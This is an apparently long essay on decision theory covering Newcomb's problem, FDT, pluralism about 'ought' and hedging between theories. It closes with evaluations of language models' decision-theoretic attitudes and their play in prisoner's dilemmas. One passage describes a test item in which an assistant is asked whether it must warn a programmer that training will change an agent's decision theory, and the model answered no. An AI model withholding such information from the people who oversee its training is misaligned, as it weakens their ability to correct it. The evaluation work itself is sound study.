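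Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes their claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in such problems whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate. Schwarz replies that the claim is true or false depending on what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. A two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz grants that FDT may come out ahead in many fair problems on some reading of "depends", but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

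Skalse considers another reply, that a follower of X and her rival do not really face the same problem. Two agents' problems can be the same in three ways:

- **Physically.** The agents have the same options, with the same consequences and payoffs.
- **Experientially.** They observe the same things before they choose.
- **Epistemically.** They assign the same probability to every proposition.

Here the agents' problems are the same physically and experientially, but if the agents know which theories they follow, the problems differ epistemically. A follower of X can treat her choice as evidence about what X permits, and so about the opaque box, but her rival can't use his choice this way.

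If two problems count as the same only when they match epistemically, Skalse's argument fails, but so does the one-boxers' argument from earnings. A CDT agent who knows she follows CDT can work out that she will take both boxes and that the opaque box is probably empty, while an EDT agent who knows she follows EDT can work out that hers is probably full. The two agents would therefore face different problems, and comparing their earnings wouldn't show which theory is better.

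One could also say that X is right to recommend the clear box, because its followers get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse finds this reasonable but not entirely satisfying. The rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either, so what is rational would seem to depend on which theory an agent already follows.

Some theories may have no consistent recommendation here. Suppose X recommends whichever box the agent knows holds more money, and she can work out what X permits. X can't permit only the clear box, because the opaque box would then hold $2,000. It can't permit the opaque box either, because that box would then be empty. The problem is a paradox for such a theory rather than a test that it fails. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits something.

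Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that every theory does worse than some rival in some problem, so they gave CDT agents the option to decline their offer. In Skalse's problem, nobody loses money, and followers of X only gain less than they might have.

### When winning gives little guidance

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) criticize outcome-based scoring more generally. They work on AI safety, where they often hear that one can choose between CDT, EDT and newer theories by asking which gets the most utility. They examine four possible meanings of "winning" and argue that none gives much guidance.

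It could mean avoiding dominated strategies, which are plans that are certain to leave an agent worse off than some other plan would. Everyone agrees that such plans are bad. But to avoid them, an agent only has to behave *as if* she were maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. This requirement doesn't determine which probabilities she should have, so two people with very different beliefs can both meet it. She also doesn't have to use exact probabilities when she deliberates.

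Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Some methods provably approach the best possible results if an agent can keep trying things and observing what happens. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that people can't do this for the outcomes they care about most. For example, nobody can try many ways of making advanced AI safe and start again after a catastrophe.

Past success is a guide to the future only if the same causes are still at work. An agent needs some reason to believe that they are. If her only reason is that such beliefs have served her well before, her argument is circular.

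Finally, people sometimes say a theory performs badly because it recommends something that seems clearly wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that these people are judging the theory by their intuitions about what to do, not by its consequences.

They conclude that people also need principles that are not justified by performance. Examples are Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

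One reader of the essay objected that they knew of nobody who thought avoiding dominated strategies was enough to guide action, and another couldn't tell whom the essay was arguing against. A third said that "winning" was a loose word that could also cover fitting the evidence and taking advice. The reply was that this looseness was the problem, since nobody had given the word a precise meaning that worked.

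Another reader defended judging agents by whether they win as a good way to see what is wrong with taking both boxes. An agent's choice can affect whether a situation arises, so an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a million will rarely see a million. CDT agents can agree with that, but once the million is in front of them, they see no reason to count situations they are not in.

The essay is more convincing about what to believe than about Newcomb's problem. The worry about long-run performance matters less in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers all know the payoffs, can work out what would happen over a thousand rounds, and disagree only about what that would prove.

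### A wide and natural class of problems

Success-first theorists don't have to claim that one theory is best everywhere, and Greene suspects that none is. Doctors know that some drugs are better than others, even though no drug is best for every patient. Someone has to construct Skalse's problem from the recommendations of the theory it defeats, and nobody is likely to face it. Problems with predictors, copies, blackmailers or no prediction form a much more natural class. FDT matches or beats its rivals in many of them, including the four environments compared earlier.

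Skalse's argument still allows decision theories to be ranked. Let Y be a theory that agrees with X except in the problem Skalse builds from X, where Y recommends the better box. As long as payoffs depend only on what agents do in the problem at hand, followers of Y do better than followers of X in that problem and equally well in all others. Somebody can build a problem that defeats Y too, but Y is still an improvement on X. Similarly, no consistent theory of arithmetic of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians don't conclude that all such theories are equally strong.

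This is the best answer that success-first theorists have, but they must still decide how to add up results across a class of problems. For instance, the blackmailer in the earlier example demands $1 and threatens hardly anyone who would refuse. Among all agents, those who would refuse therefore lose an average of 10 cents, while those who would pay lose $1. Among agents who have received a threat, those who pay still lose $1, but those who refuse lose $1,000,000. FDT agents do better on the first average and CDT agents on the second, even though the people and payments are the same.

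Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz prefers to compare how well the theories do across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them, and CDT usually does better on that measure. Schwarz admits to having no proof that this measure is the better one.

Someone deciding what kind of agent to build has good reason to average over all agents, because what she builds affects who gets threatened. But she can change an agent's values as well as its decision theory. A CDT agent who is too proud to give in will refuse to pay blackmail, and one who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem rarely comes up. If they did well, it would be as much because of their values as because of CDT.

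Schwarz also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse even over a whole life. A man is glad to exist but sure that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. One commenter replied that if every father had reasoned this way, the chain could never have started. Schwarz answered that the story requires only a reliable connection between the father's choice and the son's, not a perfect one. Success-first theorists could exclude the case because the son's existence depends on someone else's choice, but they would then have to explain why a predictor's choice to fill a box is different.

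People comparing decision theories could instead weight each problem by how likely agents are to face it. That works when they know the environment. When they don't, they have to rely on their own probabilities for which problems agents will face, and they can disagree about these as much as they do about Newcomb's problem.

### Payoffs compared with theorems

Set theorists also judge axioms by their results when they use extrinsic justification. Decision theorists have an easier task in one respect, because everyone who faces Newcomb's problem would rather have a million dollars than a thousand. Mathematicians disagree about which theorems they want. Some count the Banach-Tarski theorem against the axiom of choice, while others are happy to accept it. Unlike theorems, money also comes in amounts that one can average.

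But it is easier to say which results an axiom deserves credit for than which outcomes a decision does. A mathematician who doubts the axiom of choice can see that it gives every vector space a basis, and if she wants that theorem, she can count it in the axiom's favour before accepting the axiom. A two-boxer wants the million just as much, but she can't count it in favour of taking one box unless she first agrees that a decision can deserve credit for money it did not cause, which is most of what she and the one-boxer disagree about. Erica's measure, Chloe's measure and the experiments in Greene's table each favour the theory of whoever proposed them.

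Axioms can also fail in ways that everyone recognizes. Kunen derived a contradiction from Reinhardt's proposed axiom and the axiom of choice, so set theorists had to give up one or the other. They would also have to reject an axiom that implied the wrong answer to a calculation.

The closest thing to a contradiction in decision theory is an agent who pays money and gets nothing for it. EDT agents pay $2,000 to avoid looking at a light, and CDT agents pay 20 cents to cancel a sale that they could decline for free. These cases are better evidence than the money one-boxers win, because the agents lose money by their own choice. FDT agents avoid both losses, but they let a blackmailer ruin them when they could have escaped by paying a dollar. Defenders of all three theories have explanations for these losses, and so far none has had to give up a theory the way set theorists gave up Reinhardt's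 axiom.

Set theory therefore has the better test, though a limited one. Its results helped settle the dispute over the axiom of choice because most mathematicians wanted what the axiom offered. They have not settled the continuum hypothesis, and Woodin changed his mind about it as new results came in.

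## Why pluralism leaves the question of what to do

Judging by results has settled neither the continuum hypothesis (CH) nor Newcomb's problem. Pluralists such as Hamkins think CH needs no settling, because it is true in some universes of sets and false in others. Decision theorists could similarly hold that taking both boxes is rational in one sense and taking one box in another. Justin Clarke-Doane argues that pluralism can end a dispute about sets but not one about what to do, because someone who knows which choice is rational in each sense still has to act.

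### Many sets and many oughts

The argument begins with a problem for realists about mathematics, who believe in mathematical facts that don't depend on human minds. Sets have no observable effects, so it is hard to explain how mathematicians' beliefs about them could be reliable. As Clarke-Doane explains in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, the realist may assume that these beliefs are true and that mathematicians have reasons for them, and only has to explain why the beliefs match the facts. But mathematicians who accept the axiom of choice (AC) could easily have rejected it, and they would not have run into a contradiction that revealed their mistake.

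Pluralists can explain why mathematicians are right about sets. If every coherent account of sets has objects that fit it, mathematicians can hardly go wrong. For example, if there are "shmets" as well as sets, and they are just like sets except that the axiom of choice is false of them, then mathematicians who rejected the axiom would have been right about shmets. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, makes an exception to pluralism for arithmetic, because without definite facts about whole numbers there would be no definite facts about which theories are consistent.

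If pluralism is right, people who disagree about the axiom of choice disagree only about words. They are like two geometers who use "line" differently, one for Euclid's lines and the other for Bolyai's. Neither is wrong, and each can keep studying their own subject.

Now suppose that "ought" works the same way. Say that an agent *causally* ought to choose the option with the best expected effects, and *evidentially* ought to choose the one that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem she causally ought to take both boxes and evidentially ought to take one. Both statements are true, but she still doesn't know what to do. Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, gives an argument that one can adapt to this case:

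1. Suppose that knowing she causally ought to take both boxes were enough to settle what to do.
2. It would still be enough if she learned something else, because whatever follows from one premise also follows from that premise and another.
3. But when she also knows that she evidentially ought to take one box, she can sensibly wonder which "ought" to act on.
4. So knowing that she causally ought to take both boxes was never enough. The same reasoning applies to any other fact about what she ought to do.

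Clarke-Doane admits that the logical rule in the second step doesn't strictly apply, because a decision is not a statement and so can't follow from premises. The argument extends one made in 1903 by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that someone can know every descriptive fact about an act and still ask whether it is good. In the "new open question argument", Clarke-Doane adds that someone can know that an act is good, or that she ought to do it, and still ask whether to do it. On this view, she settles that question by forming an intention, not by learning another fact.

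A set theorist can publish theorems from both ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH. But someone facing Newcomb's problem has to take either one box or both, even if she decides by tossing a coin. Pluralism about rationality doesn't help her choose. If she accepts Bales's view that CDT and EDT are two ways to make "rationally permissible" precise, she knows that each choice is permissible in one sense and not in the other, but she still has to make one of them.

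### Objections

One could object that one kind of "ought" is privileged. If physicists found that causation was a fundamental part of nature and evidence a human invention, the causal "ought" might seem to be the real one. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If being privileged is a descriptive fact, the agent can ask why she should act on it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. Even if everything one community calls tasty contained a particular chemical element, that wouldn't give that community better taste. But if being privileged means deserving to be followed, a rival kind of privilege will favour the evidential "ought", and the agent will face the same problem again.

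The philosopher Sarah McGrath suggested that "ought" may have no alternatives. Clarke-Doane replies that the argument doesn't need any. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can help, but she doesn't also need to check that she *ought* to help. So even if there were only one kind of "ought", she could still ask whether to consult it. This reply is less convincing for Newcomb's problem, where the agent already knows the ordinary facts about the boxes but still doesn't know what to do.

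The philosopher Ramon Das objects that mathematics and ethics don't differ here, because pluralism about sets also leaves open the practical question of which concept of set to use. Clarke-Doane answers that people ask what they ought to do in order to find out what to do, but nobody studies sets for that reason.

Das still has a point. Mathematicians sometimes have to make a single choice too, as when the developers of a proof assistant decide what to build into its kernel. But they can choose for convenience, and people who prefer another system can use it instead. One-boxers and two-boxers both want as much money as possible, but that shared aim doesn't determine which box or boxes the agent should take.

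### Eklund's criticism

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, agrees that there is a serious problem but thinks that Clarke-Doane describes it badly, because rival kinds of "ought" are too easy to invent. For example, we could define "ought+" so that someone ought+ to do whatever she ought to do, unless it is helping a person across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives nobody a reason to refuse to help on Thursdays. A person can reply that she cares about what she ought to do, not what she ought+ to do.

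Eklund thinks a rival is a threat only if it plays the same role in decisions. Imagine a community whose word "ought" guides action exactly as ours does but applies to different acts. We might wonder whether to decide with our word or theirs. If we ask which word we *ought* to use, the answer is presumably ours, but they can get the opposite answer by using their own word. There seems to be a further question about which word to use, but nobody can state it without taking sides.

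One-boxers and two-boxers are much more like these communities than like people who worry about Thursdays. Both use "rational" to decide what to do, but apply it to different acts. However, Eklund requires the role to be part of a word's meaning, not just a result of what its users believe. One-boxers and two-boxers may mean the same thing by "rational", in which case they contradict each other and at least one side is mistaken. Pluralism is an option only if they mean different things, and nobody has shown that they do.

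Eklund also asks what it means to say that the facts don't "settle" a decision. If it means that someone can know what she ought to do without being moved to do it, many philosophers already believed that. If it means that her reasoning has not reached its last conclusion, the claim may be false, because that conclusion may well be "I ought to take both boxes". Clarke-Doane relies on the idea that there can be no rival to "what to do", since a person can do only one thing. Eklund replies that this is true of an actual decision but not of any judgement that comes before it.

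Clarke-Doane calls questions about what to do objective because only one answer to them is possible. Eklund points out that this doesn't show that any answer is *correct*. A diner who may order only one dish has to choose, but there need not be a correct dish. Eklund seems to be right, which limits what Clarke-Doane's argument can establish about decision theory. An agent can't follow both CDT and EDT when they conflict, but this leaves open whether either is correct.

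### Decision theories as tools

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* holds that neither theory is correct. Computer scientists have several formal models of computation, such as Turing machines and register machines, and they use whichever suits the problem without asking which is the true one. The essay recommends treating decision theories the same way, and says that people resist this because they trust their ordinary idea of a choice in cases where it no longer works.

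The essay illustrates this with someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground, which would be a better outcome but isn't a real option. According to the essay, Newcomb's problem has a similar defect, because it treats taking one box and taking two as open options while assuming that the agent can do only what the predictor foresaw. One reader answered that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent has, so anyone who could float should.

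Another reader accepted the comparison with models of computation but argued that decision theorists might be able to prove that some theories are better than others, just as computer scientists prove which models are equivalent and which can do more than others. A third reader asked what "better" would mean without a standard, and added that most people who argue about decision theory don't seem to be choosing tools. Some argue that EDT gives us a reason to cooperate with beings elsewhere in the universe, which sounds like a claim about what is rational.

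Treating theories as tools works well for someone writing about Newcomb's problem, who can state which reading of "better" she means and calculate the answer. The agent facing the boxes has already stated her purpose, to get as much money as she can, but the essay's own readings of that purpose support different choices, so she still has to pick a reading. On both the essay's view and Clarke-Doane's, no fact settles this choice for her, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

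### Three questions under one name

Some of the disagreement comes from using the name "decision theory" for answers to three different questions:

- **Acts.** Which option is rational for this agent now?
- **Policies.** Which pattern of choices is it best to have?
- **Procedures.** Which method of choosing should someone build into an agent?

The best act can differ from the best policy. In transparent Newcomb, where the agent sees into both boxes before choosing, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, but a follower of either theory can agree that a policy of taking one would have made her richer. The choice of procedure is a further question, because different procedures can produce the same policy. One agent might calculate expected values while another follows the rule "never take the second box", and the rule may take less computation and be harder to get wrong.

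Philosophers who defend CDT are mostly concerned with which acts are rational, while people who design AI systems are mostly interested in which decision procedures to build in. A philosopher can therefore consistently hold that taking both boxes is rational and advise a designer to build a one-boxer, just as a coach who wants to win can tell the players not to think about winning.

Rival theories often recommend the same procedures. Designers who followed CDT and designers who followed EDT both built one-boxers for the mixed building, because no predictor had examined the agents yet.

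The theories don't always agree on how to design an agent. Suppose a designer who follows CDT finishes her agent at noon. She wants it to take one box if the predictor examined it after noon, because her design affected that prediction, but both boxes if the prediction was based on evidence gathered before noon. She also wants it to cooperate with later copies of itself, but not with a twin that already existed. A designer who follows FDT would see no reason to treat the cases before and after noon differently.

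Agreement about decision procedures helps people who build agents, but it doesn't settle which act to choose. Someone already standing in front of the boxes in Newcomb's problem can't go back and redesign herself before the forecast was made.

### Acting while unsure of the theory

Perhaps she can act sensibly without knowing which theory is right, as people do when they are unsure about the weather. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that she should hedge, giving a theory more weight when it implies that more is at stake. One way to do this is to multiply the expected value each theory assigns to an option by her credence in that theory (the probability she gives it), add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

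Let *e* be her credence in EDT and 1 − *e* her credence in CDT. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is better by $979,000 according to EDT ($990,000 − $11,000), and taking both is better by $1,000 according to CDT. So one-boxing wins when

*e* × $979,000 > (1 − *e*) × $1,000,

which means that *e* is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. A person who is 99% sure of CDT should take one box.

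This is the same threshold as in the building with mixed rooms, where one-boxing earned more if more than about one room in 980 had a predictor. The rule treats doubt about whether a theory is right like doubt about whether a room has a predictor. But someone can count the rooms with predictors, whereas no count could show how often EDT is right.

Two examples support hedging. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. It seems foolish to risk the cure for some gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million and the gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Here it seems foolish to leave the transparent box. In both cases, CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking only the opaque one, so neither theory fits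 both reactions, but hedging does. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

Another of their arguments involves a $5 book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct. According to both EDT and CDT, the agent would do better to keep the $5 and take one box (EDT) or both (CDT). Yet if lives depend on her choice, refusing to buy the book seems reckless, and only a rule that takes her uncertainty into account can explain why.

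In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) concluded that this approach provides strong new arguments for preferring CDT. The later paper argues that altruists should usually *act* as EDT recommends. The two conclusions are compatible, because someone can think CDT is more likely to be right and still hedge towards EDT.

Altruists should do so because a large universe probably contains many agents who reason alike. Suppose that the opaque box holds ten doses or none and the transparent box holds one. One-boxing is then better by 8.8 lives according to EDT, and two-boxing is better by one life according to CDT. An agent with only 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes if she considers her own case alone. But if her one-boxing makes it one percentage point more likely that each of about 1,025 others in the same position will one-box, then under the rule she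 should one-box too.

### Whether the values can be compared

These calculations assume that a dollar of expected value counts equally under both theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that CDT and EDT agree on how good the outcomes are and differ only in the probabilities they use. A life saved, for example, is worth the same on either theory.

One objection is that this scale favours EDT unfairly, because agents who reason alike raise the stakes for EDT and leave them unchanged for CDT. One reply is that such agents can also lower the stakes for EDT. In one example, an agent can win money for a charity, while her evil twin faces the same choice for half the amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin's presence halves the stakes for EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, but leaves them at $10,000 for CDT.

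That answers the charge of bias, but the choice of scale is still open to dispute. Two theories can agree about the value of outcomes without agreeing about what gives someone a reason to act. A convinced two-boxer thinks the $979,000 is no reason at all to take one box, rather than a large reason that probably fails to apply. If we instead give the theories an equal say, by counting the difference between the two options as 1 unit according to each theory, one-boxing wins only if her credence in EDT is above 50%. This scale has a serious drawback, because it ignores the difference between a million lives and a stick of gum, but it shows that the 0.1% threshold depends on which scale she uses.

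The rule for hedging also needs its own defence. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, observe that people often treat such a rule as the default for uncertainty about what one ought to do, even though little positive argument had been given for it. One rival is "My Favourite Theory", which tells the agent to follow whichever theory she finds most likely, so an agent with 99% credence in CDT would take both boxes. One reader of *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, a post in which MacAskill presented the hedging approach, asked why anyone would need the approach when updateless decision theory is probably better. If that theory is only probably better, the uncertainty that the rule is meant to handle remains, but this doesn't show that the rule handles it correctly.

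If the agent is unsure whether to hedge, she seems to need another rule for that uncertainty, and then another for her uncertainty about that rule. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for their argument that someone can solve it. They also leave open what kind of "ought" the hedging rule involves. Someone who is unsure about ethics can say that she morally ought to do one thing and rationally ought to hedge. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what an agent rationally ought to do, so an agent who is unsure between them can't draw that distinction. The hedging rule gives her a third "ought", and she can ask whether to act on it, as she did with the first two.

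## Whether more intelligence settles foundational choices

A more intelligent reasoner might not settle which axioms to choose, because only some of the effects of greater intelligence should make reasoners agree. Such a reasoner could prove more from the axioms it already accepts, discover unforeseen consequences of rival axioms, think of better axioms, or come to find different premises compelling.

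### Proving more from accepted axioms

People who accept the same axioms and logic should agree on more as they get better at proving things. AI systems showed this on a large scale in 2026.

In December, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space. An operator moves the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space is one example, and it maps its own axis into itself. The question was whether every operator that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor must also map some smaller flat piece of the space into itself. The piece must pass through the origin, contain its own limit points, and include more than the origin. Claude constructed an operator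 that maps no such piece into itself.

In 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming to prove the opposite. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate kernels accepted Claude's proof, and that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who accepts those axioms now has to give up the 2023 claims. A kernel rejected the proof when the auditors left out the axiom of choice, so the proof as written depends on that axiom. The theorem itself may not need choice, because Lean's library uses it freely. Someone who rejects choice can still read the result as "if choice holds, then …", as Sierpiński's readers did. The proof shows that the result follows from accepted axioms, but it gives nobody a new reason to accept them.

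The same is true of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved in November with another internal Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. It is stated in terms of polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is, roughly, how much flipping it changes the result on average. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial of degree *d* varies enough, some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*. PSI's proof gives a lower bound of about 1/*d*⁶.

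*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how this limits quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks up *T* bits of its input, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that it answers yes. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can predict what the quantum algorithm would probably answer. This works for most inputs and takes only polynomially more lookups.

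Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote this. He believed it because it came with a Lean certificate and other experts had understood it, so nobody had to ask how confident the model was. Four of those experts had already written an exposition.

These are among many recent results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI systems are proving general theorems as well as finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the proportion at 21% in OpenAI's October release. They also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, 42% of which came with a complete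 Lean proof.

We can learn little about the choice of axioms from a count of solved problems, however, because a problem needs an exact statement to get on the list. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) puts 18 under logic, foundations and set theory. Such a list could include the continuum hypothesis (CH), but not the question of which axioms we should use to decide CH.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in November with internal Claude models, illustrates the difference. Bishop gave the example of a number that is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is not, which nobody could compute. The number is now known to be 1. But Bishop objected to the logic, and a constructivist can repeat the objection with any open problem.

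AI systems have also proved theorems about foundations. The recent result on New Foundations shows how strong Quine's set theory is, meaning how much one has to assume to be sure that it is consistent. That is useful to someone who doubts the theory's consistency, but it isn't a reason to prefer the theory to ZFC.

### Finding unforeseen consequences

A reasoner who can prove more will also discover unexpected consequences of rival axioms, some of which would make everyone agree. If an AI system derived a contradiction from a large cardinal axiom, set theorists would abandon the axiom, as they abandoned Reinhardt's. An AI system might also prove Woodin's HOD Conjecture, and set theorists would then agree that no exacting cardinal can exist above an extendible one.

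They would not have to agree about CH. A proof of the HOD Conjecture would remove an obstacle to Woodin's programme and make CH more attractive to people who share his aims, but Hamkins could accept the proof and still believe in many universes of sets. Woodin has already changed his mind about CH once as new theorems were proved. If theorems are proved faster, set theorists may change their minds more often and still disagree.

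Unforeseen consequences in decision theory usually show up in new cases, such as the light that makes EDT agents pay a fee and the sale that makes CDT agents pay to cancel it. An intelligent reasoner could invent such cases quickly, but it would find problem cases for every theory, since Skalse's recipe produces one for any theory.

The cases would do more to end the dispute if they counted mostly against one theory. Suppose a thorough search showed that one theory's followers often lose money they could have kept, by that theory's own standards, while followers of its rivals rarely do. Many of the theory's defenders would probably give it up. Nobody has done such a search, so greater intelligence could help by carrying one out.

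### Finding better axioms

A new idea can end a dispute that neither side could win. For example, the nineteenth-century definitions of calculus let mathematicians keep its theorems without relying on infinitely small quantities. A more intelligent reasoner might think of a principle about choice that one-boxers and two-boxers both accept and that settles Newcomb's problem.

The record in decision theory is less encouraging. Functional decision theory (FDT) was a new idea, but it only added a third position to the dispute, because two-boxers were not looking for a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem. A new axiom unites people when it gives them something they all wanted, as the axiom of choice did for algebraists.

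It is also unclear how others would recognize a better axiom if an AI system found one. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that people know many things they cannot directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. An AI system might likewise know the answer to a philosophical question even if nobody can check that answer.

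One of the essay's other examples, the Sleeping Beauty problem, is more controversial. Experimenters toss a fair coin while a woman sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, she should assign a probability of one third to heads, and "halfers" say one half. The essay's author claims to know that thirders are right, but many halfers are just as sure of their answer. The two sides share no standard that settles their disagreement, whereas almost everyone agrees about the age of the universe because they share standards for judging explanations, such as preferring simple ones. An AI system could perhaps know which decision theory is right, but people would still need a reason to believe that it did.

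### Changing what seems compelling

Reasoners may also come to agree because their intuitions change. What people find obvious about a subject often changes as they study it for years. If intelligence improves these intuitions, then agreement among very intelligent reasoners would be good evidence that they are right. But intuitions can also change for reasons unrelated to truth. Kimi, for example, became more favourable to CDT because of how experimenters scored its games.

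Language models allow a rough test, because researchers can put the same questions to many models of different ability. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. It has two kinds of question:

- **Capability questions** have answers that nobody disputes, such as what EDT recommends in a given case.
- **Attitude questions** ask what the model itself would do, or which argument it agrees with.

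More capable models gave answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

All models may lean equally towards EDT, with the better ones just better at working out what it recommends. To test this, researchers compared answers to capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario, so understanding doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

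The trend is strongest among Anthropic's models, where capability correlates with a preference against CDT at 0.97. The preference correlates equally well with the flagship models' release dates, so the cause could be anything Anthropic changed between releases. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation with capability is only 0.55. If intelligence alone made models dislike CDT, one would expect the two companies' models to show a more similar trend.

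It is also hard to say which theory the models prefer, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions. Emery Cooper, who works on the dataset, looked at 17 questions where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain the model's disagreement with EDT on those. In one of the 13, modelled on the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and Eells's version of EDT both recommend smoking.

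Cooper left out another 16 questions as poor measures of attitude. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could easily say the same.

### Playing against a similar model

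Kundu and colleagues tested what models do as well as what they say. They had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma after telling each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and repeated each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

| Model | What happens as the similarity score rises |
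|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Goes from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at a score of 80% (7 times in 10), then falls back to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

The models rarely gave the common good as a reason for cooperating. They mostly reasoned that cooperation was best for themselves, because a similar player would probably choose as they did. GPT 5.4 mini tended to follow causal decision theory, reasoning that it had no control over the other player, and so defected even at 100%.

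Even models that reason like EDT agents can disagree about what a similarity score means. Suppose two players with a similarity score of 70% each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A model could assume that the other player copies its choice 70% of the time and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 1. Or it could assume that the other player copies its choice 70% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 1.4, but defecting is now worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. In the reasoning that Kundu and colleagues examined, most models made the first assumption and a few made the second.

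Unlike the dispute over CDT, this disagreement is about the facts, and more information about the other player could settle it. But the models were not careful about the facts. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the score as noise when told that it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A consistent EDT agent would ignore such a score, because it is not evidence of how the other player will choose. The experiment therefore shows that many models have picked up EDT's style of argument, but not that they reached EDT through reflection.

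### Agreement through shared training

Language models usually take one box when asked directly about Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* found this for every model it tested. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found it again in early 2026 for seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven were also thirders about Sleeping Beauty and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

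Such unanimity would be strong evidence if the models had reached their answers independently. Suppose that each of seven models has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and we start with no idea of the answer. If the models are independent and all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. If they all learned the answer from the same source, they would agree whether it was right or wrong, so the odds would be only 7 to 3.

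Language models are much closer to the second situation. Their developers train them on largely the same text, and some also train on output from other companies' models. One reader of the earlier test noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega" and described the problem as a dispute between CDT and EDT. Both habits are common on the forum LessWrong, where most people take one box, and the reader thought most philosophers would not use the name "Omega".

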